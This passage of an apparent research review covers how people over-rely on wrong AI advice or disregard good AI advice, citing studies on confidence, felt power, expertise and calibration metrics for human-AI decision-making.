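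In the third experiment, people with AI were much too confident. They reported an average confidence of 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, but only 10 percent of their answers were correct. People with neither AI nor money at stake reported 29.6, and 28 percent of their answers were correct, so their confidence was about right on average.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that advice contradicting a person's tentative answer would normally make the person less sure, but in their experiments it made people more sure. They suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. But they also say that people may have trusted the AI or felt that answering had become less risky, and their experiments can't separate these explanations.

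Money helped somewhat. It made people consult the AI less, from 5.3 to 4.5 questions out of six in the fourth experiment, and their accuracy rose. Among people without AI, money had no detectable effect on accuracy in the last two experiments. As in Shaw and Nave's experiment, this suggests that people with AI had knowledge they were not using.

But financial incentives did not restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". Under these rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. In the fourth experiment, people with AI were right 16 percent of the time and wrong 76 percent of the time, so they lost an average of six cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent, mainly because they declined to answer more often.

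In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared without participants asking for it, and the results were much the same. Search engines and writing tools increasingly show AI answers by default, so people who never decided to consult an AI may still be less inclined to admit that they don't know.

### Bad advice and the overall value of AI

An experiment in which the AI is almost always wrong can't show whether people are better off with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI almost always got wrong because following a reliable AI is often sensible, and so hard to distinguish from over-reliance. Some of the stronger models they tested often got five of the six questions right. The researchers say it is unknown whether people would stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually correct. If people did, they would often benefit.

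Shaw and Nave's experiments included correct advice as well as wrong advice, so they allow a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be to help people. In the first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points compared with working alone, and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3 points. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, access to the AI would help them on average as long as it was right more than 36 percent of the time. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would score about 67 percent, compared with 46 percent alone.

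For participants who received incentives and feedback in the third experiment, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 53 percent. An AI that is right half the time can therefore help people who know little but slightly harm those who know more.

These thresholds assume that people would be no more likely to follow wrong advice if it were rarer. They might be, because a long run of correct answers gives them less reason to check. The total number of mistakes could still fall, even if people caught a smaller share of the AI's errors.

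Research in health care suggests that the benefits are often real. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that about 86 percent reported favorable results on outcomes such as accuracy, time saved and user acceptance. They warn that this figure does not measure how well such collaboration works, because the studies differed widely and few tracked patient outcomes.

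### Whether people notice the AI's influence

Over-reliance should be easier to correct if people notice it. Ren (2026) tested this in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university. They gave a first answer and a confidence rating for each of 24 multiple-choice questions, which involved logic, reading data or judging whether a claim was credible. A third of the students then gave a final answer without help, and the others discussed the question with ChatGPT first. Half of the ChatGPT users also answered three questions about their own reasoning before deciding.

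The study did not alter ChatGPT's answers, about two-thirds of which were right. Students who used it without the extra questions got 72.4 percent of their final answers right, compared with 65.8 percent for students without it. Their confidence was also 7.7 points higher. But when ChatGPT was wrong, their final answer matched its answer 62.4 percent of the time.

After each question, the students rated how much the AI had influenced them. Their average of 5.2 on a seven-point scale shows that they were aware of its influence. But their ratings were only weakly related to whether their final answers matched ChatGPT's. The correlation across questions was 0.24, compared with 0.51 among students who had to reflect on their reasoning. The students who reflected also accepted wrong advice less often, 39.7 percent of the time.

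Ren concludes that students with ordinary access to ChatGPT tended to underestimate their reliance on it, but the evidence is weak. Ren compared students' ratings of their own reliance with their behavior, measuring each relative to the average for all the ChatGPT users. That method can show that one group rated its reliance lower relative to its behavior than another group did, but not that either group underestimated its reliance.

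Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Students who accepted 62.4 percent of wrong advice and were still right 72.4 percent of the time must have agreed with ChatGPT in at least 80 percent of cases, but Ren reports 59 percent. The precise numbers may therefore be unreliable, especially those based on this measure of reliance.

Students in the study also explained their results after learning whether they had been right. Those with ordinary access to ChatGPT were more likely than the reflective group to credit their own ability and effort when they succeeded and to blame the AI or the question's difficulty when they failed. If this also happens outside the laboratory, an AI's correct answers could make people feel more competent while its mistakes do little to correct that impression.

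### Experts

Experts can compare an AI's answer with what they already know, which should make them harder to mislead. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Before rating each one, the radiologists saw a rating they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

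According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. Experience made little difference when the suggestions were correct, but the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right when the suggestions were wrong.

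Even so, wrong suggestions misled many of the most experienced participants. The gap between results with correct and wrong suggestions includes the benefit of the correct ones, so it overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with working alone. Sánchez also notes that suggestions were wrong far more often than in real clinical systems and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* likewise found less automation bias among radiology residents with more training, but the study included only 20 residents and used written cases. Experience may not protect against every kind of error. In a later study by Mosier's group, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

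Wrong advice from humans can mislead people in the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested whether physicians who have learned about AI's weaknesses can still fall for its errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual resources. Half got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with serious errors inserted for three patients.

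About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Other physicians, unaware of each participant's group, scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

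Only half of the recommendations in the second group contained errors, so the errors probably lowered scores more in those cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three patients, the drop was about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone or only missed the benefit of good advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that training did not prevent the problem but not whether training reduced it.

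Radiologists have done better with a real system. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of double reading. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support, so there was no sign that radiologists using it missed more cancers.

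Sánchez suggests the difference between tasks may come from how easily people can check the advice. A radiologist can look again at the spot an AI has marked. To check a fluent diagnosis, a physician has to do much the same reasoning as she would without the AI, and feeling that she already understands the case gives her little reason to start. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

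## Disregard of good advice: when users feel they need no help

A physician who feels she understands a case may dismiss an AI's diagnosis when it differs from her own. People who feel competent give more weight to their own view, whether or not they are competent. When they aren't, they turn down advice that would have helped them.

The mistake of rejecting good advice is easy to miss because the user usually makes the same decision she would have made without the AI.

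### How much weight people give to advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Psychologists measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the nurse expects a patient to stay in the hospital for 10 more days, an AI predicts 6, and she settles on 9. She has moved one day out of a possible four, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

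If the patient leaves after 8 days, her first estimate and the AI's were each off by two days, in opposite directions. Their average would have been exactly right, while her final estimate is off by a day. Averaging seldom works this well, but its error is never larger than the mean of the two errors, so it is sensible for someone who can't tell which estimate is better. Researchers often use averaging, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5, as a benchmark.

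Most people give advice much less weight than their own opinion. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting in a 2000 paper on advice from other people. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If the errors are unrelated and neither side tends to guess too high or too low, it is

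best weight = s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the size of the user's typical error and a is the size of the AI's. If the nurse is typically off by 3 days and the AI by 1.5, she should give its estimate a weight of 0.8, and her final estimates will typically be off by about 1.3 days. But if she believes that she is typically off by only 1 day, the same formula tells her to use a weight of 0.31. Her final estimates will then be off by about 2.1 days, which is better than she would do alone but worse than if she had copied the AI. She has judged the AI correctly and lost accuracy only by misjudging herself.

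### Feeling powerful

The closest evidence on how empowerment affects the use of advice comes from research on power, in which the advisers were people. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) defines power as the capacity to influence others, partly through control of resources, rewards or punishments, and proposes that feeling powerful makes people surer of their own judgment and so less willing to take advice.

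The first study surveyed 208 incoming business students, most of whom still had full-time jobs. The students rated their own power at work, and about four coworkers of each student rated how readily that student took advice. Coworkers rated the students who felt more powerful as slightly less ready to take advice. However, the simple correlation was only −0.09, and it became statistically significant only after adjustment for factors such as how good a leader the coworkers thought the student was.

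The experiments were more convincing. In one, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Each then wrote for two minutes about a time they had power over others, a time they lacked it, or what they had eaten in the past three days. After rating their confidence, they saw another person's supposed estimates and could revise their own.

| Wrote about | Confidence in first estimates (1 to 7) | Weight of advice |
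|---|---|---|
| Having power | 4.32 | 0.19 |
| Lacking power | 3.90 | 0.28 |
| Meals | 3.96 | 0.26 |

The supposed estimates were the correct values, rounded to the nearest dollar, so everyone would have gained by moving their own estimates toward them. People who recalled having power moved theirs least, although their first estimates were no more accurate than those of people who recalled lacking power.

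Advice is rarely that good. In the last experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities and saw real estimates from other students, which varied in quality. Those who recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who recalled lacking it. Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.086). See and colleagues also compared each group's results with those it would have had by always averaging. Students who recalled having power did $1,542 worse than averaging and the others $498 worse, a difference less likely to be chance (p = 0.013). The evidence that feeling powerful made students waste advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made their final estimates less accurate.

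Confidence statistically accounted for part of the effect in all four studies. But See and colleagues measured confidence and did not vary it, and in the coin experiment, power still reduced advice-taking after they controlled for confidence.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, asked whether people who feel powerful at least listen to experts. In their third experiment, 199 students estimated people's weights from photographs, after a similar writing task. Some learned that their adviser had been among the top 5 percent of performers in an earlier session, and others that the adviser had been average. The researchers counted how often students ignored the advice completely:

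| Wrote about | Average adviser | Top 5 percent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Lacking power | 31.0% | 6.7% |

Students who recalled lacking power listened much more to the better adviser, while those who recalled having power made no distinction. All of them knew how good their adviser was, but feeling powerful seems to have stopped the second group from acting on that knowledge. This matters for the hypothesis because empowerment can help people who can tell good advice from bad only if it makes them more selective.

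Tost and colleagues think experts threaten the standing of people who feel powerful, making them competitive and more confident. In a fourth experiment, all 202 participants recalled having power. Those who expected to compete with their adviser in a later task ignored an expert's advice on 38.7 percent of estimates, compared with 15.1 percent for those who expected to cooperate.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, in May 2025. According to Poets&Quants' *After losing tenure Francesca Gino maintains her innocence* (2025), a committee found her guilty of research misconduct in 2023. She denies it, and this paper is not among the four at the center of the case. The Many Co-Authors project collects information on where the data in her joint papers came from, but it publishes her co-authors' answers without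 vetting them.

The effects can also be surprisingly large. In the second experiment by Tost and colleagues, the weight of advice was 0.63 among people who recalled lacking power and 0.14 among those who recalled having it. A very similar writing task produced a much smaller gap, 0.28 to 0.19, in the coin experiment by See and colleagues. The smaller gap is probably the safer guide.

Having power over other people is different from user empowerment. The nurse may feel able to overrule her tool even if she can't give orders to any colleague, and a hospital director who controls hundreds of jobs may feel unable to judge a risk rating. But the two feelings overlap. In a survey of 63 students, See and colleagues measured power with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want" but also "If I want to, I get to make the decisions", which is close to felt autonomy. They think power has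 its effect by raising people's confidence in their own answers, which is close to felt competence.

An AI tool that makes people more confident but no more accurate might therefore lead them to discount its advice. This is an inference from experiments with human advisers. If rivalry partly explains their results, the effect could be weaker with software, or stronger among people who fear that the software will replace them.

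### Overrating one's own ability

Studies of AI advice have examined the confidence that people bring to a task. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. Its 249 participants answered logic questions with help from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little, which limited how well they performed with it.

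In a study by He and colleagues, a tutorial gave participants a more accurate view of their own performance, and those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. But the tutorial could have the opposite effect on people who had underrated themselves. A general warning against overconfidence might do the same, since some people who hear it already trust themselves too little.

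Psychology Today's *Can We Trust the Recommendations of AI?* (2026) describes a more recent pair of studies in which people had to choose a few items from a larger set to survive on the moon. In the first study, participants could decide whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations before choosing. In the second, they chose first, then saw recommendations and could revise their choices. The researchers had made the recommendations worse for half of the participants in this second study.

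Hardly anyone knows much about surviving on the moon, but Grawitch, one of the researchers, reports in *The Judgment Problem Behind AI* that participants who rated their own expertise higher were less likely to use the recommendations. Their self-rated expertise was unrelated to how well they did. Grawitch later found that, among participants who had declined to revise their choices, those who said they did so because they felt confident rated their expertise about a point higher than the rest.

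These participants had little means of telling good recommendations from bad, and feeling expert did not help them do so. Ignoring the AI protected them from poor advice but also made them miss good advice. Participants who found the AI trustworthy instead tended to adopt its recommendations regardless of quality. Both results are correlations, because the researchers varied the quality of the advice but not how expert people felt.

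### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People might also reject an AI's advice because it comes from a machine. Research on this seems contradictory at first. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people tended to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. When participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, for instance, they gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to advice from other people.

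Differences in what participants had seen explain much of the contradiction. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the algorithm perform were much more willing to choose it than those who had. In the 2019 experiments, people generally received advice without learning how accurate it was, so they saw no errors to hold against the algorithm.

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's. The preference also depended on expertise. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

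What people say about an AI adviser can differ from what they do with its advice. In the experiments in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants rated advisers on personal and societal problems as less competent when they knew the advisers were AI, but there was no evidence that they rated the recommendations lower. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, yet tended to adjust their moral judgments toward the AI's advice.

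People may judge advice more by whether it fits what they already think than by who gives it. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people found health advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI, but how well the advice matched their intuitions often made a bigger difference. Judging advice this way works against users, because advice that matches their intuition rarely changes their decision, and advice that could correct a mistake feels wrong to them.

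### What disregard costs

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

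The researchers compared the radiologists' judgments with those of an ideal reasoner who combined all the information correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also didn't account for the overlap between the two, the same correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues assume in their model. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to a radiologist with AI help. The Swedish screening trial suggests that this isn't inevitable, since AI support there helped radiologists find more cancers.

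Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In a yes-or-no decision, a person who sees the AI's answer and still scores below it must, by the override condition, have rejected more correct advice than wrong advice. Losses of this kind therefore come from disregarding good advice, although people may also have accepted some wrong advice. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and as AI improves, it will be better than users at more tasks.

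In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people on average rejected good advice in about 14 of every 100 cases and accepted bad advice in fewer than three, so rejecting good advice caused about five times as many mistakes.

The opposite happened in the chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people followed most of the wrong advice and rarely ignored correct advice. Part of the difference may come from whether people got the advice before or after forming their own judgment. See and colleagues suggest that people who get advice first have had no chance to become confident in a judgment of their own, so feeling powerful might make less difference to them. If that is right, asking people to answer first will lead them to reject more advice, both good and bad.

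### When users know something the AI doesn't

Rejecting advice can also be the right decision. Tost and colleagues accept that ignoring an adviser works well when the adviser knows much less than the person deciding. A user can also be right to reject advice from an AI that is more accurate overall if she has information it lacks, such as a shopper's knowledge of her own taste. In the X-ray experiment, the AI's predictions were based on the image alone. Clinical histories made the radiologists more accurate, so a radiologist who overrules the AI because of something in the history may well be right.

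Experts in a trivia tournament were unusually good at judging when to keep their own answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and played 24 matches with AI teammates. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since overtaken by newer ones. The question writers had aimed for questions that neither the players nor the AIs could easily answer alone. On the questions that teams discussed, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers, explanations and confidence scores from two AIs before giving a final answer.

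The players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59.4 percent of the time. The final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, more than the 77.6 percent possible by always picking a correct AI when at least one of the two was right. Teams missed only 3.9 percent of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases they had first answered correctly.

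These rates look much better than those in the ten datasets, but the players often knew that they needed help. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or little confidence in their own, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time. They also had a real stake in winning and saw how their AI teammates performed from question to question.

The players did much worse when one of the two AIs agreed with their wrong answer and the other was right. In those cases they failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time, which Gor and colleagues call confirmation bias. Agreement is often a reasonable sign that an answer is right, but here it made the players more confident in a mistake.

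Knowing more did not make teams better at using AI. The teams that best balanced the two kinds of error had middling skill, while at least one strong team rejected too much good advice and a weak one accepted too much bad advice. Gor and colleagues think expertise makes people overconfident in their first judgments. With only nine teams, the evidence is tentative.

Something similar happened in the other part of the game, in which players and AIs raced to answer first and a wrong answer cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from answering. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, while the other, a strong team, lost points. Teams usually muted too late, but in 18 percent of cases they muted an AI that was still useful, on average almost 10 questions too early out of 20.

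One researcher watched recordings of the discussions and noted what each team based its decision on. Players relied on their own knowledge of the subject in 35 percent of decisions, and 92.4 percent of those were right. When they relied on the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time. Players probably cited their own knowledge on questions they found easier, which would inflate the 92.4 percent figure. Still, the result supports the view that experts should overrule an AI when they can say what they know that contradicts it.

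People can feel less sure of themselves after overruling an AI. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people playing a money-sharing game. After a short conversation with another player, each participant predicted how much money that player had given them. They then saw an estimate presented as an AI's, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own, and made a final prediction. Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell most among those who rejected it.

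See and colleagues found the opposite when students estimated tuition fees. The students' confidence rose after they saw the advice, whether or not they had recalled having power. That advice came from real students and would sometimes have been close to the participant's own estimate, while the advice in the money game always conflicted with the participant's answer. Neither experiment had a group without advice, so some of the change in confidence may have come from answering twice. But if overruling an AI does make people doubt themselves, a nurse who rightly rejects a rating could feel less competent afterwards than one who accepted it.

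Soleimanof and Neufeld also examined how well each participant's confidence matched their accuracy. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48 percent of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence. Among the others, confidence made less difference to whether they took the advice.

This is close to the moderation the hypothesis describes, since the link between feeling sure and rejecting advice depended on calibration. However, the study measured the calibration of people's confidence in themselves, not of their trust in an AI. It also measured whether people moved toward the advice, not whether they were right to do so, and the advice was unrelated to the truth. Someone who kept her answer because she had good reason to feel sure was using her confidence well, but someone who felt unsure and moved toward the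 advice had no better than an even chance of moving in the right direction.

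## Measuring calibration and testing the hypothesis

Soleimanof and Neufeld compared how sure participants felt with how often they were right, which showed whose confidence was justified. Testing the hypothesis requires a similar comparison for trust in the AI. Researchers can make this comparison in several ways, and a user can look well calibrated on one measure and careless on another.

### Trust questionnaires

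The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the AI. But a rating of 5 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so it can't show whether someone trusts an AI too much. Asking people how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right would solve that problem, but it wouldn't show whether they can tell which recommendations are right.

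People's opinions of an adviser can also be a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Since the human advisers had no detectable effect either, it may just be hard to talk people into giving a different amount.

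The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes found a mismatch in the other direction. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes their three experiments, in which more than 1,250 people could win or lose real money on investments. Most said beforehand that they would rather get financial advice from a human. They made a provisional decision, were randomly assigned advice from a human or an AI, and could then change the amount they invested. They changed it about as much in response to the AI's advice as to the human's.

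In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less. A low score on a trust questionnaire would therefore have been a poor predictor of whether someone would resist bad advice. This may not be true everywhere. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decision-making.

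Musso and Kappes did not examine how good the investment advice was. Giving equal weight to both advisers is sensible only if they are equally accurate, so the experiments measured reliance but not calibration.

### Agreement, switching and first answers

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or something similar. Sixteen reported how accurate people's final decisions were. Eight reported the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that matched the AI's. Eight reported the switching rate, or how often people changed their first answer after seeing the advice.

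Neither rate depends on whether the nurse or the tool was right. Suppose the nurse and a colleague each see 100 patients. As in the earlier example, the tool is right for 80 of them, each nurse alone would be right for 70, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The figures in the last two columns are also invented.

| Right at first | Patients | Nurse ends up right | Colleague ends up right |
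|---|---|---|---|
| Both nurse and tool | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the tool | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Only the nurse | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 77 |

Both women switch to the tool's answer for 25 patients and end up agreeing with it for 87, so these measures don't show that the nurse makes four fewer mistakes.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that can distinguish the two. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI's advice is right. The nurse corrects 18 out of 24, or 0.75, and her colleague 16 out of 24, or 0.67. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. The nurse keeps 7 out of 14, or 0.50, and her colleague 5 out of 14, or 0.36.

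Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance means much alone, because someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. When there are two possible answers, relative AI reliance equals h in the earlier model and relative self-reliance equals 1 − f. Adding them and subtracting 1 therefore gives discrimination, h − f, which is 0.25 for the nurse but only 0.02 for her colleague, who accepts wrong advice almost as readily as correct advice.

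Many of the 22 experiments used an older measure of over-reliance, which counts every wrong recommendation that matches the user's final answer. By this measure, the nurse over-relies on the tool for 13 of the 20 patients it gets wrong, including six for whom she had made the same mistake before she saw the rating.

Schemmer and colleagues' measures have drawbacks too. People must answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments, and answering first may make them reject more of it. The measures also ignore most cases. The nurse's relative self-reliance is calculated from only 14 of 100 patients, so a score of 0.50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.77. Many experiments give each person only about 20 cases. If the AI is wrong in five of them and the person's first answer is right in three or four of those, that person's relative self-reliance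 depends mostly on luck.

### Accepting too little, or accepting the wrong advice

A user can score badly because she accepts too little advice overall or because she accepts the wrong advice, and these problems have different remedies. Guo and colleagues' 2024 decision-theoretic framework separates the losses caused by each. It compares the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often each combination of clues goes with each answer.

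Suppose the nurse and the tool disagree about 100 patients (these numbers are again invented). Forty of them take heart-slowing drugs, and the tool is right for only eight of those. It is right for 54 of the other 60. An ideal decision-maker would overrule the tool for everyone on the drugs and follow it for everyone else, and so would be right for 32 + 54, or 86, patients.

The nurse accepts the tool's rating for only 40 of the 100 patients, 30 who don't take the drugs and ten who do. She is right about 56 of the 100. Guo and colleagues would next ask how well anyone could do while accepting only 40 ratings. The best choice would be to accept the ratings for 40 patients not on the drugs, where the tool is nearly always right, and overrule it for the other 60, which gives 70 right answers.

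The reliance loss is 86 minus 70, or the 16 right answers she could not have reached by accepting 40 recommendations, whichever 40 she chose. The discrimination loss is 70 minus 56, or the 14 right answers she missed because of which 40 she accepted.

The hypothesis holds only if feeling in control reduces the nurse's discrimination loss, because overruling the tool more often would, by itself, increase her reliance loss.

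To calculate the losses, a researcher has to know what information the user had. That is easy in a laboratory where everyone sees the same eight facts. In a hospital, a nurse may also notice that a patient looks gray. If nobody records this, the researcher will base the "ideal" decision on less information than the nurse had and set the standard too low.

### When the moderator is part of the outcome

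Researchers who measure discrimination will want to test whether people with higher scores benefit more from feeling empowered. If they calculate discrimination and decision quality from the same decisions, the overlap between the two scores will determine much of the result in advance.

Write D for discrimination (h − f) and A for the average of the two acceptance rates. The formula for decision quality in disagreement cases can then be rearranged as

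Q = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A + D/2

So if A stays the same, each extra point of discrimination adds half a point of quality, whatever people are like. This follows from the algebra, so a study that reports it has not made an empirical discovery. When the AI is right in half of the disagreement cases, the middle term is zero and quality depends only on discrimination.

Even people with no ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones would appear to confirm the idea. Suppose everyone tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each of 20 recommendations, ten right and ten wrong. If the researcher then uses the results to divide them into good and poor discriminators, the good half will have been right about 59 percent of the time and the poor half about 41 percent.

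The same algebra can hide a real benefit. If feeling empowered made everyone better at telling good advice from bad, a regression that included D would attribute all of the improvement to discrimination and none to empowerment. It would also match an empowered participant who scores 0.30 with an unempowered participant who has the same score. The unempowered participant is probably the better judge of advice, because the empowered one may have needed the boost to reach that score.

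One remedy is to test how well people can tell good recommendations from bad ones, using separate cases, before changing how empowered they feel. The test has to use the same AI and the same kind of task, because a nurse who can spot bad risk ratings may be poor at spotting bad investment advice.

The test also has to be long. Suppose people's true discrimination varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and they typically accept 70 percent of correct advice and 40 percent of wrong advice. With ten correct and ten wrong recommendations that contradict people's first answers, about half of the variation in test scores would be luck, and the estimated moderating effect would shrink by about half. With 40 of each, luck would account for roughly a fifth of the variation. Because people and AI disagree in only about a third of cases, a researcher would need about 240 cases to get those 80 disagreements,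 unless they selected cases where the AI is right and people are usually wrong, and cases where the AI is wrong and people are usually right.

The other remedy is to train a random half of the participants to recognize bad advice. Because chance decides who gets the training, the two groups should start out alike. But training can change more than calibration. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, practice with feedback seemed to help mainly by making people better at predicting incomes. Training could also make people feel more competent, in which case the researcher would have changed calibration and empowerment together.

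### What causes what

Feeling empowered could correlate with good calibration and good decisions without causing either. A nurse with 20 years' experience feels competent, recognizes the tool's mistakes and makes good decisions because she is skilled. In a survey of nurses, skill alone could produce the correlations among all three.

Differences in skill could make calibration look like a moderator. Feeling competent matches actual skill more closely in people whose confidence is well calibrated, so among them it will also correlate more strongly with good decisions. A researcher would then find the interaction that the hypothesis predicts, even if making people feel more competent had no effect on anyone's decisions.

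Assigning people at random to feel more or less empowered solves this problem, because the two groups should then be about equally skilled. Measuring how accurate people are without advice can check this.

Calibration could instead be a mediator, as the results from the clothing store suggest. If participants made to feel more empowered do better than the others on the discrimination test, only calibration measured before the experiment could still serve as the moderator.

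The effect may also run the other way. Once the nurse learns that the tool does badly with heart-slowing drugs, she may feel more in control of it. Randomly assigning the training and then asking people how competent and autonomous they feel would show whether the training increases those feelings.

Statistical mediation analysis is a weak substitute for such experiments. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 218 people judged six job applicants from their CVs with the help of an AI's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Participants trusted the inaccurate scores less and deviated more from them, though they deviated less if they saw explanations.

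The researchers had recorded in advance a plan to test whether participants distrusted bad scores because the system seemed less competent. While writing the paper, they added an earlier step, in which bad scores violated participants' expectations and this made the system seem less competent. They disclose this change, and the new order is plausible. But they only measured violated expectations, and someone who has already decided that a system is incompetent may report being let down by it. A better test would lead some participants to expect more from the system than others.

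### How close existing studies come

The table lists studies roughly by how closely their designs match the hypothesis. "Varied" means the researchers assigned a factor to participants, and "measured" means they only recorded it.

| Study | Empowerment | Calibration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tost and colleagues | Varied felt power | Varied the adviser's quality and told people about it | How often people ignored advice |
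| Soleimanof and Neufeld | Measured confidence | Measured confidence against accuracy | Movement toward the advice |
| Hou and colleagues | Varied felt autonomy | Neither | Purchases and returns |
| Faas and colleagues | Varied the number of options | No bad advice to detect | Accuracy |
| Ma and colleagues | Did not vary it | Varied through practice with feedback | Accuracy |
| Roos | Neither | Measured trust | Reliance and accuracy |
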